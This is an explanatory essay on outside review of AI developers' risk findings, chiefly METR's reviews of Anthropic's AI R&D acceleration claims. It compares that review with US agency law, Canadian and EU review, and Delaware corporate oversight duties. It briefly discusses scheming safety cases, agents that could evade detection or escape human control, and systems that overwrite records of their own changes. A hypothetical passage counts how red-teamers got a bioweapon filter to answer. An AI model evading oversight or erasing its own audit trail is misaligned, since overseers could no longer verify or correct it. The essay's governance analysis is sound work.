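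*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..." In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Brinsa also reports that METR used the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

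METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low, but concluded that those models had plausibly crossed the threshold. METR hardly disagreed with Anthropic's private view of the threshold, since both used the word "plausible." It disagreed more with what Anthropic told the public. Only a reviewer who had seen both the private and public versions could have noticed the difference between them.

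An estimate of 1.97 is weak evidence that the true figure is below 2 unless the estimate is very precise. If it had no bias and a standard error of 0.3, as the reviewer's estimate did in the earlier example, the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be about 46%. If the estimate also ran 0.1 too high, as Anthropic's doubts about it might suggest, the chance would still be about a third. Reporting only "not yet" leaves out these odds, which are most of what a reader would want to know.

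Whether a plausible crossing is enough to overturn the company's determination depends on who has to prove what. In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed it. If developers must always rule out a crossing, METR's finding overturns the determination, but if a best estimate below the line is enough, the estimate of 1.97 is acceptable. METR did not find that the models had crossed the line, so it did not substitute its own answer as a de novo reviewer could. Its approach was closest to reasonableness review, since it also faulted how Anthropic had worded the result.

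The wording of the test leaves further room for argument. For example, it is unclear whether AI must cause the whole doubling. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone accounts for a factor of only 1.8. The result also depends on the starting point, because researchers already had some help from AI in 2024 and 2025. A comparison with those years will show a smaller acceleration than one with a time before AI assistance.

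METR used figures like those in these examples in a broader study published the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which it made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Its team, equal to 2.5 full-time staff, worked from August 12 to October 29, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The team had internal benchmark scores and training data and interviewed roughly 15 employees, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not test the unreleased models itself and, as Brinsa notes, had not asked to.

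METR's main calculation, based on a composite of many benchmarks, found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other defensible analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other developers' models, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out. Considering all the evidence, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said that 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. METR roughly estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

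METR treated weak evidence fairly consistently. In May it gave little weight to a staff survey that made AI's effect look small. In the autumn it also gave little weight to informal Slack polls in which Anthropic employees said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A reviewer that discounted weak evidence only when it favored the developer would be holding one side to a stricter standard.

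Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, put the conclusion differently from METR's review. After reading the study and Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Her remark is consistent with the review, which covered the models of July 15, because the study described October. Reviewers should state the date to which their verdict applies, since a company moving this fast can make a determination that is defensible at the time but wrong by the time anyone reviews it.

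### Who decides what the public sees

In October 2025 Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in the company's own report. METR considered their scope, the reasons given for them, whether they struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. It found that the redactions were small and justified and that Anthropic had marked each one in place. This was a nearly explicit reasonableness review, since METR did not ask whether it would have struck the same balance. METR also pushed for more disclosure about how far Opus 4's capabilities exceeded those of an earlier model, and Anthropic added a description of the evidence it had withheld.

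The written terms for the review of October 20, 2026, were harsher, allowing Anthropic to redact any part of it or veto its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that the company made no redactions and that they made minor edits after its feedback, but that none of their conclusions changed during the publication review. Even an unused veto weakens the evidence a little, because readers cannot know whether a company with that right has blocked other reviews.

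METR set out its approach to risk assessment on October 14. Under its transparency terms, METR may disclose whether a company has used its redaction rights and whether any finding depends significantly on what the company removed. A day later, Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access and said it expects evaluators to have expertise in how evaluations can go wrong and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their analysis.

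In the November study, METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

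Because the hidden evidence was open to interpretation, readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its accuracy, whereas with a single decisive number they would only have to trust that METR had copied it correctly. METR conceded that they must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal," as Brinsa reports, and Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. In effect, the public now defers to METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR has no model to release and, METR states, accepts no compensation for this work. But nobody outside the two organizations can check whether METR's own reading of the evidence was reasonable.

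Anthropic's scaling policy also lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of the August report, but the Trust had not done so when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the provision in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic can revise the policy, and its latest revisions, listed in the August report, include changes to redaction, transparency, governance and review.

### Reviews at other developers

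The nearest thing to a comparison across companies is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR test internal models and examine nonpublic evidence, and METR wrote a private report for each of them. According to a METR thread reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which nonpublic evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR was answering its own questions about risk rather than checking a developer's answer, so the issue of deference hardly arose.

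METR now proposes to do more work of this kind by analyzing a developer's internal incidents, whether the developer's agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's progress. An assessor that starts from its own questions is less likely to overlook something the developer left out of its argument, as Anthropic left out acceleration short of full automation. But then nobody may examine the argument on which the developer based its decision.

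At OpenAI, METR has mostly examined evidence and methods. It tested GPT-5 before the model's release in August 2025 and had the company answer an assurance checklist, which METR later adapted for Anthropic. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers increased its confidence that its measurements were not misleading. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's openly downloadable models, METR reviewed the methodology of the experiments that OpenAI ran under its safety framework and made recommendations. In October 2025, it published details of the recommendations and of OpenAI's follow-up. This was closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation than to review.

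The reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case judged it afresh but had little access, almost the reverse of METR's work at Anthropic. They could find undefined terms and possible counterexamples by reading the argument. Without facts about how a company uses its model, however, reviewers can show that the company has not proved its conclusion but will struggle to show that the conclusion is false. METR's May 2026 review similarly found that Anthropic had not proved its case, but METR could then use its own tests of the model to judge whether the conclusion was true anyway.

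The DeepMind reviewers lacked a definition of "severe harm," which more access would not have supplied. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees this kind of difficulty throughout the field. Cotra argues that companies do not yet make structured, standardized claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. The factor-of-two threshold is one of the few numerical ones, yet neither METR nor Anthropic could say with confidence whether the company was above or below it.

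## How courts review the reasoning of government agencies

US judges often review technical decisions made by people who know far more about the subject. When a federal agency decides how cars must protect their occupants, or how much radioactive waste is likely to leak from a storage site, the people affected can usually take the agency to court. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which Congress passed in 1946, requires judges to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious," but does not define either word. Judges have since turned this standard into a test of the agency's reasoning.

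A court takes the questions in roughly this order:

1. May the court review the decision at all? Congress sometimes forbids it.
2. Did the law give the agency the power to do what it did? Judges answer this for themselves.
3. Did the agency follow the required procedure? For most rules this includes publishing a proposal and inviting comments from the public.
4. Was the decision itself arbitrary? Here judges read the evidence the agency had and the reasons it gave, and ask whether the reasons connect the evidence to the choice.

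A court that finds a decision arbitrary normally sends it back to the agency instead of deciding the matter itself.

### Reasons have to date from the decision

In the late 1960s the US Secretary of Transportation approved a six-lane highway through Overton Park in Memphis that would have destroyed 26 of the park's 342 acres. Federal law prohibited funding for a highway through a public park unless there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative, and the Secretary never explained why the alternatives failed that test. When local residents and conservation groups sued, the government produced affidavits, written for the lawsuit, stating that the Secretary had made the decision himself and that the facts supported it. Two lower courts accepted the affidavits.

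In *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to rely on affidavits that gave reasons put together after the decision. It ordered a new review based on the full record that the Secretary of Transportation had when he made the decision. The Court said this review should be "searching and careful," but that a court may not substitute its judgment for the agency's, so judges may have to uphold a decision they disagree with even after examining it closely.

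The ruling also gave officials a good reason to record their findings when they make a decision. If they do, judges will not question them about the decision without strong signs of bad faith. The Secretary had recorded no findings, so the justices allowed the lower court to call the people involved to testify.

The rule against late reasons goes back to a dispute over company shares. While the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganize a utility holding company, the company's managers openly bought 12,407 of its 159,269 preferred shares. Under the plan, these would have become more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The SEC refused to let the managers convert their shares as other investors could, citing duties that it thought courts already imposed on managers.

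In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Supreme Court found that courts had not imposed the duty on which the SEC based its order. The SEC's lawyers had a better argument, which was that managers control the timing and course of a reorganization and the SEC knew from experience how they could exploit this. The justices would not uphold the order on that ground because the SEC had not relied on it when it made the decision. The SEC then reconsidered the case, adopted the better argument and reached the same result, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1947.

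The SEC case took four years to arrive at the same answer. Appeals courts affirm a trial judge's correct result even if the judge gave a wrong reason, since sending the case back would be wasteful. The justices treated the SEC differently because Congress had given this judgment to the agency, and a court that supplied its own reasons would be making the judgment in the agency's place. METR's May 2026 verdict on Anthropic's automated R&D claim would have failed under the *Chenery* rule, because METR accepted the conclusion on evidence that was not in the company's report.

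### Airbags and the four failings

In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which protect people without their having to do anything. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's safety agency, estimated that these could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. It expected 60% of new cars to have airbags. But by 1981 carmakers were planning to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them off. NHTSA decided that it could no longer count on enough benefit to justify the cost of about $1 billion, and it canceled the requirement.

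Insurance companies sued. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court listed four failings that normally make an agency's decision arbitrary:

1. The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
2. It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
3. Its explanation runs counter to the evidence it had.
4. Its explanation is so implausible that neither a difference of view nor the agency's expertise could account for it.

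All nine justices agreed that NHTSA was wrong not to discuss requiring airbags in its explanation. Airbags were the obvious response if people would detach the belts, and NHTSA itself still considered them effective. The carmakers' side offered reasons in court against requiring them, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but the justices did not consider these reasons because NHTSA had not given them.

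The court split five to four on the seatbelts. In surveys, drivers with automatic belts wore them more than twice as often as drivers with manual belts. NHTSA thought these results would not carry over to the general public, because the automatic-belt cars in the surveys would not start unless the belts were connected, and their buyers were not typical. The majority accepted this, holding that judges should defer to agencies on how far a field study generalizes. But NHTSA had overlooked a difference between the two kinds of belt. A manual belt stays off until someone fastens it, whereas an automatic belt, once attached, keeps working until someone detaches it, so inertia would tend to increase its use. The majority required NHTSA to consider this effect but did not decide how large it would be.

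Justice William Rehnquist and three colleagues thought that NHTSA's explanation of the seatbelt decision was adequate, though "by no means a model." Rehnquist also argued that a newly elected administration may weigh costs and benefits differently from the last one. All nine justices applied the same test to the same documents, so the test evidently leaves plenty of room for disagreement about how much explanation is enough.

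The majority also said that an agency may act when the evidence is inconclusive, and may even cancel a safety rule because it seriously doubts that the rule will work. But the agency can't justify its choice just by declaring that there is "substantial uncertainty". It has to explain what the available evidence shows, how that evidence led to its choice and, usually, why it acted before looking for more. Under this standard, an AI developer that says nobody can yet measure a certain risk would have to do the same.

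According to a later Justice Department brief, the Secretary of Transportation required automatic protection in all new cars, rather than just writing a better explanation for the cancellation. The phase-in started in September 1986, four years after the canceled requirement would first have applied.

### Predictions at the frontiers of science

Courts have deferred much more to agencies on scientific predictions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to estimate the environmental effects of the fuel used by nuclear power plants, including waste that remains dangerous for a very long time. It told its licensing boards to assume that a permanent underground waste site would release nothing once sealed, although it had not yet found a site. It admitted that water might get in and carry radioactive material out, and it described the evidence that a suitable place existed as "tentative but favorable."

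An appeals court rejected the assumption, but in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld it by eight votes to none. The justices gave three main reasons. First, the Commission was using the figure for a limited purpose, not to choose a site or a storage method. Second, the figure was one entry in a table that was cautious overall, since the Commission assumed elsewhere that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the site closed. Third, the Commission was making predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science," where a court should generally be "at its most deferential."

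An AI developer would naturally quote the third reason but would have trouble relying on the other two. The Commission's assumption was a minor entry in a cautious table, whereas a finding that safeguards are sufficient is often what allows a release to go ahead. The Commission had also disclosed its doubts in detail, and nobody in the case seriously disputed that its assumption was more likely right than wrong.

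The third reason is questionable because, where scientific evidence is limited, the experts also know less than usual, and more of the decision depends on how much risk to accept. The United States still has no permanent site for this waste, so nobody has been able to test the prediction.

### What has changed since 2024

For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024 with *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now use their independent judgment about what a statute means, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024).

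The ruling changed the second question listed above much more than the fourth. Pierce (2026) points out in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* that the same opinion treats an agency's duty to reason properly as an important doctrine. Congress can still give an agency the power to define a term. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, courts would probably respect an agency's definition of "frontier model" if Congress had explicitly told the agency to define it, but an agency that claimed only an implied power to do so would have a weaker case than before the ruling.

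*Ohio v. EPA* (2024) shows how demanding the fourth question can be. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had rejected 23 states' plans for limiting air pollution that drifts into other states and proposed one federal plan for all of them. Commenters warned that the EPA would have to redo its analysis if some states dropped out. Courts then put some of the EPA's rejections on hold. The EPA finalized its plan anyway and added a clause keeping the plan in force for whichever states remained.

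Five justices temporarily blocked the plan. According to Hickman, Pierce and Walker (2026), in their casebook supplement *Summer 2026 Update*, the majority reasoned that the clause showed that the EPA knew about the concern, but it did not explain why the concern was unfounded. The four dissenters saw no evidence that the limits would have been different with fewer states, since the EPA seemed to have derived them from nationwide industry data. If the dissenters were right, the EPA lost because it failed to explain something that did not affect the limits.

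The court was far more lenient a year later in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah, after an environmental study of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court faulted the board for not fully analyzing the extra drilling and refining that the railway might cause. The justices reversed without dissent. They told judges to give agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of such studies, and said that a flaw in a study does not automatically invalidate the approval. The law behind these studies requires agencies to consider environmental effects but doesn't dictate the outcome, which partly explains the difference from *Ohio v. EPA*. Still, an agency can hardly predict from the words "arbitrary and capricious" how closely a court will examine its reasoning.

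A third recent case concerned a change of position by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency had told e-cigarette makers that it would not insist on particular kinds of studies. In July 2021, after the companies had applied for approval, an internal memo described the lack of a randomized trial or a long-term study of users as a "fatal flaw." An appeals court found the FDA's refusals to approve flavored products arbitrary, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned that decision in 2025, according to Reason's *The Supreme Court Blesses the FDA's Rejection of Flavored Nicotine Vapes*. Hickman and colleagues see a more formal, two-step test in the ruling, in which a court asks whether the agency changed its position and, if so, whether it acknowledged the change and gave good reasons for it.

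Under that test, a reviewer would credit Anthropic for acknowledging its late amendment to the ASL-3 security standard, but would want a better reason for the change than that it was minor.

The Supreme Court may weaken *State Farm* itself. Wildermuth (2026), in *The Brave New World of Administrative Law*, finds that the justices increasingly decide APA cases by the text of the Act and by rulings from the period when Congress passed it. Pierce wants to keep the duty to give reasons but concedes that the text offers a good case for weakening it. When Congress wrote the APA, the Court's latest ruling on the meaning of "arbitrary" was a 1935 decision that upheld an order simply because a lawyer could suggest a plausible justification for it. *Chenery* might better withstand such an argument because it is three years older than the Act.

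Other recent rulings address only whether courts can hear a challenge. On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court held that the law on temporary protected status, which shields some foreign nationals from deportation, bars courts from hearing nonconstitutional challenges to its termination for Syrians and Haitians, according to Dorsey (2026), a law firm. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Emphasizes That Threshold Questions Can Reshape Regulatory Litigation* (2026) treats rulings on such preliminary questions as a trend. Reviewers of AI developers have a similar problem, because they often need the developer's consent to see anything.

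### Canada and the European Union

In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada took nearly the opposite approach to *Loper Bright*. Canadian courts presume that they should review an official's decision for reasonableness, even when the official has interpreted a statute, except on matters such as constitutional questions. But the official's reasons must still justify the decision. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to parents who turned out to be Russian spies, and an official canceled his citizenship under an exception for the children of foreign government employees. The court ruled for Vavilov because the official had not addressed strong arguments that the exception covers only families with diplomatic immunity. It also held that reasons must reflect what is at stake for the people affected. Under that rule, a developer would have to explain a finding about biological weapons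 more fully than one about minor fraud.

EU courts overturn complex technical and economic assessments only if they find a "manifest error." In *Commission v. Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case that the European Commission lost, the EU's highest court held that judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusion. In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), a lower EU court upheld a precautionary ban on an antibiotic in animal feed even though a scientific committee had not found that the evidence justified one. The court held that officials could depart from the committee's advice only for reasons of comparable scientific quality. A developer that overrules its own testers could reasonably have to meet the same condition.

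### Evidence on how the doctrine works

Hard-look review should in theory catch bad reasoning whether an agency's decision is liberal or conservative. Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein tested this in *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (2008), using appeals court votes on decisions by the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents were far more likely to find conservative agency decisions arbitrary than liberal ones, and Republican appointees showed the reverse pattern. Both tendencies were especially strong when presidents of the same party had appointed all three judges on a panel. Miles and Sunstein thought their results might justify a softer form of review, though they did not conclude that politics dominates judges' votes.

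These results add to the case for an AI review team with mixed views on the risk. Three people who already expect disaster can probably find an "important aspect" that a developer failed to consider, and three who think the danger is hype can probably decide that nothing important is missing.

Critics also worry that hard-look review slows agencies down. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), Thomas McGarity argued that agencies that fear losing in court pile up analysis to protect themselves or avoid making rules altogether. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, examined the volume and speed of federal rulemaking from 1950 to 1990 and found mixed and relatively weak evidence of a serious or widespread slowdown. Pierce disagreed in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012), arguing that the problem lies in important,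 contested rules, which make up a small share of the total.

Averages can hide such a problem. Suppose an agency makes 80 routine rules that take a year each and 20 difficult ones that take five years each. The average is 1.8 years. If fear of the courts makes the agency abandon all the difficult rules, the average falls to one year, and the agency looks faster. A study of finished rules would count 80 instead of 100, but it could not show that the missing 20 mattered most.

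The history of the car restraint rule partly supports both sides. By 1983 the government had issued about 60 rulemaking notices on the subject, and the litigation added to the delay. But much of the delay came about because successive Secretaries of Transportation changed the policy, and the requirement would have stayed canceled if the court had not intervened.

The equivalent danger for AI developers is that staff write longer risk reports without doing more testing, or stop recording awkward questions because a reviewer might ask why nobody answered them.

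### The four failings applied to a safeguards finding

A hypothetical developer's safety framework treats safeguards against biological misuse as sufficient if people without specialist training are unlikely to get substantial help with a weapon, even over several weeks of trying. The framework lists two acceptable measures: a filter that blocks dangerous requests and a limit on who can use the risky abilities. The developer tests its filter on 5,000 single requests and finds that it blocks 99.2% of them. It also pays 20 outsiders to attack the filter for 40 hours each. It then releases the model to everyone, and a short memo records its finding that the safeguards are sufficient.

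According to the memo, another month of testing would let a competitor launch first. That is an improper factor in judging whether the filter is sufficient, because under the framework, sufficiency depends on what attackers can achieve. The developer may consider its launch date when deciding what to do next, but the date has no bearing on whether the filter works.

The memo also never discusses limiting access. This omission is the closest match to the airbags example because the developer's own framework already included that alternative, and the developer dropped it without explanation.

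The memo then states that no tester got a complete answer, but the test log shows that one did, in the 31st hour. Here the explanation contradicts the evidence, and it would do so even if the memo's author had honestly forgotten the log.

Finally, the memo concludes from the 99.2% figure that an attacker has less than a 1% chance of success. That is the chance for one request. If every rephrased request had an independent 0.8% chance of getting through, someone who sent 200 would succeed at least once with a probability of

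1 − 0.992²⁰⁰ ≈ 80%

Real attempts are not independent, and one answer may not amount to substantial help. But a figure for a single request is not an estimate for several weeks of attempts, whichever expert opinion one accepts.

Now suppose the developer has fixed the weakness the tester found and writes a better memo. The developer explains that restricting access would shut out many legitimate researchers and add little protection, because the company now closes an account after ten blocked requests and can usually recognize people who open new ones. On the same simple assumption, an attacker with ten attempts has about an 8% chance of getting one answer. The developer also argues that the 20 testers were more skilled than the attackers the framework is meant to guard against.

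A reviewer might doubt that last argument and prefer another month of testing. But *State Farm* leaves the question of how far a test generalizes to the decision-maker's expertise, so the finding would probably stand. The reviewer might also think that an 8% chance is too high for a biological weapon. Hard-look review offers little basis for that objection if the framework sets no threshold more precise than "unlikely" and the developer has adequately explained its reasoning.

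### How far the comparison holds

Courts defer to agencies partly because a legislature gave the agencies the decision. In *Chenery*, the justices did not want to intrude on a field that Congress had reserved for the SEC. No legislature asked AI developers to decide how much danger the public should accept. Developers took on that decision themselves when they wrote their safety frameworks, which they can usually rewrite.

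Agencies must also answer public comments on their proposals. The EPA lost in *Ohio v. EPA* because it had not done so properly. A developer typically announces its finding when it releases the model, and outsiders who see a mistake have no right to a reply. Rehnquist's argument about elections doesn't apply to developers either. Voters can replace an administration that accepts too much risk, but people who never use a company's products have little influence over who runs it.

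These differences undermine the case for giving developers the deference that courts give agencies. A reviewer who defers in this way treats the company as if it had a public mandate. But the doctrine's requirements for sound reasoning do not depend on a mandate. Anyone who makes a decision that could seriously harm others can look at the relevant evidence, consider the obvious alternatives and explain the choice. If anything, the lack of a mandate strengthens the obligation to explain.

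*Chenery* is harder to transfer. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) observes that courts uphold statutes and lower court judgments on grounds the original decision-makers did not give, and refuse to do so only for agencies. It traces the difference to the limits on how Congress may delegate power. If that is right, the rule does not directly apply to a private company, and a reviewer who finds better evidence for a developer's conclusion is free to use it. Reviewers should consider such evidence when deciding whether a model is dangerous today, but the developer's original reasons still matter for its next model, as they did with Anthropic's staff survey.

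An older kind of deference may fit developers better. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), which the justices discussed at length in *Loper Bright*, an agency's opinion did not bind the court but could persuade it. Its weight depended on how thorough the agency had been, whether its reasoning was valid and whether it had been consistent over time. *Skidmore* also concerned officials doing a public duty, but a developer without such a duty can meet all three tests. A reviewer taking this approach would give the invented developer's first memo almost no weight. The reviewer would give the second memo a fair amount of weight on what the testers did and how the filter performed, but much less on whether an 8% chance is acceptable.

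## The business judgment rule and why courts defer to company directors

US courts defer much more to company directors than to government agencies. An agency has to show a judge how its evidence led to its choice, while directors who informed themselves and had nothing personal to gain rarely have to justify a decision, even one that lost the company a fortune. Most leading AI developers are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts would apply this business judgment rule to their boards.

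### A presumption in the directors' favor

Delaware law puts a company's board in charge of its business, and the business judgment rule follows from that. In the usual wording, from *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), courts presume that directors "acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief" that they were serving the company. According to H2O's *Aronson v. Lewis*, part of an open casebook for law students, a shareholder who sues can overcome this presumption only with evidence that the directors were uninformed, lacked good faith, or acted for some purpose other than the company's interests, such as personal gain from a deal. Being uninformed counts only if it amounts to gross negligence, which is well beyond ordinary carelessness.

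If the shareholder fails to rebut the presumption in the directors' favor, the decision stands, and the court doesn't consider whether it was good. H2O's *The Duty of Care* gives the example of American Express, whose directors passed up a tax saving worth $80 million in today's money and got nothing convincing in return. A New York court cleared them. If the shareholder rebuts the presumption, the directors generally have to prove that the transaction was fair.

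Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, wrote that directors are not liable just because a judge thinks their decision "stupid," "egregious" or even "irrational," provided they used a rational process or tried in good faith to serve the company. Of the six standards applied earlier to the invented uplift trials, the rule most resembles a check of procedure, except that it requires directors to have actually informed themselves.

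### Two hours to sell a company

In September 1980 Jerome Van Gorkom, chief executive of the railcar leasing company Trans Union, was approaching mandatory retirement at 65. He decided to look for a buyer for the company and settled on a price of $55 a share. He got the figure by checking how much debt a buyer could pay off from the company's cash flow, not by estimating what the company was worth. He proposed the sale to an acquaintance, the takeover specialist Jay Pritzker, who agreed to the price but wanted the board's answer within three days.

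The board met on a Saturday, and most of the directors didn't know why. They listened to Van Gorkom for 20 minutes and had no documents to study. He didn't mention that he had proposed the $55 price himself. The chief financial officer told them that it was within the range of a fair price but "at the beginning of the range." After about two hours they approved the sale. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

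In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent. They had some decent arguments. The price of $55 a share was 45% above the market price of $38, four of the five outside directors ran companies themselves, and holders of 69.9% of the shares later voted for the deal. The majority answered that a premium over the market price proves little when the directors themselves believed the market undervalued the company. It also ignored anything the board learned in the four months after the meeting, much as the *Overton Park* justices ignored reasons that officials wrote for the lawsuit. The directors lost because they had no good basis for knowing whether $55 was too low, though the court did not find that it was. They became liable for any amount by which the fair value exceeded $55.

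Insurance rates for directors rose sharply. Delaware's legislature then let companies adopt charter clauses that remove damages for this kind of carelessness, and such clauses are now standard. H2O describes the case as the only one in which Delaware courts have made disinterested directors pay for a breach of the duty of care, and calls it doubtful that a court would do so again on the same facts.

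An AI developer's board that approved a release after a short discussion, without seeing any test results, would look a lot like Trans Union's. But a board that read the full risk report, questioned the testers and then accepted a weak argument would keep the presumption. METR's objections to Anthropic's staff survey, such as its small sample and coarse answer options, would hardly matter to a court applying the rule, because they concern the quality of the evidence, not whether the directors reviewed it.

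### The duty to hear about danger

The business judgment rule covers decisions, and Delaware courts treat harm separately when it comes from directors never considering a problem. Caremark, a health care company, paid about $250 million after investigations into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and shareholders sued to recover the loss from its directors. Chancellor Allen considered their claims extremely weak, but his opinion established that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system that brings them the information they need. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" to do this would make them liable.

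Under a later ruling, *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors are liable if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or if they had one and consciously ignored its reports. Either way, they are liable only if they knew they were neglecting their duty. Delaware treats this neglect as disloyalty, so the charter clauses that followed *Van Gorkom* don't protect them. According to H2O's *Marchand v. Barnhill (Del. 2019)*, Delaware courts had dismissed every claim of this type until that case.

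*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose from a listeria outbreak in early 2015 at the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries, in which three customers died. The company recalled all its products, closed its plants for a time and, as the Delaware Supreme Court's opinion recounts, laid off more than a third of its workforce. Blue Bell had sanitation manuals and outside testing, and the lower court dismissed the suit because it seemed to attack how well the company's systems worked, not whether they existed. The Supreme Court reversed. As Midpage's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* summarizes the ruling, the board had no food safety committee and no procedure for getting regular reports, and its minutes showed no discussion of repeated positive tests for listeria. Complying with regulations was no defense, because a company can comply without its directors ever discussing safety.

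*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) applied the same reasoning to the 737 MAX, which crashed in October 2018 and again in March 2019. In both crashes, software that depended on a single faulty sensor pushed the plane's nose down. None of the board's five committees had airplane safety in its charter. Boeing's analysis had found that the result would be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software, but there was no evidence that managers told the board. After the first crash, attendance at the directors' first call about it was optional. In February 2019 they formally decided to delay any investigation until regulators had finished theirs. Zurn let the shareholders' claim proceed on both grounds, the missing reporting system and the ignored warning, without deciding whether the directors were liable.

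In the same opinion, Zurn dismissed a claim that challenged the board for letting the chief executive retire with unvested shares. That was a business decision, and the board could reasonably have wanted to avoid more bad publicity. Without direct evidence of bad faith, the shareholders had to show that the decision "lacked any rationally conceivable basis."

Neither court considered whether the directors had estimated the danger correctly. If Boeing's directors had received the ten-second analysis, discussed it every quarter and sincerely concluded that trained pilots would react in time, the shareholders would have had a much weaker case, even though the directors would have been just as wrong. In *Sounding the Bell for Proactive Risk Oversight* (2019), WilmerHale reassures directors that Delaware courts don't examine after the fact how effective a board's system was.

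The White House accord requires a board committee to receive reports from each company's internal team and outside auditor. This would give AI developers the kind of reporting structure that Blue Bell and Boeing lacked. Directors who received a critical audit report could not later claim that nobody had warned them, but they could still disagree with it and approve the release.

### How the duty might apply to AI developers

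Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* (2026) applies the oversight duty to companies whose AI systems can change their own code or training with little human review. In its view, a court would consider whether the directors made sure they would hear about the risk, not whether they understood it. If a system overwrites the records of its own changes, managers have nothing to audit and so nothing to report to the board. The post recommends permanent logs, human approval of the changes and regular reports to a board committee. Choosing to leave these out to save money makes bad faith easier to argue.

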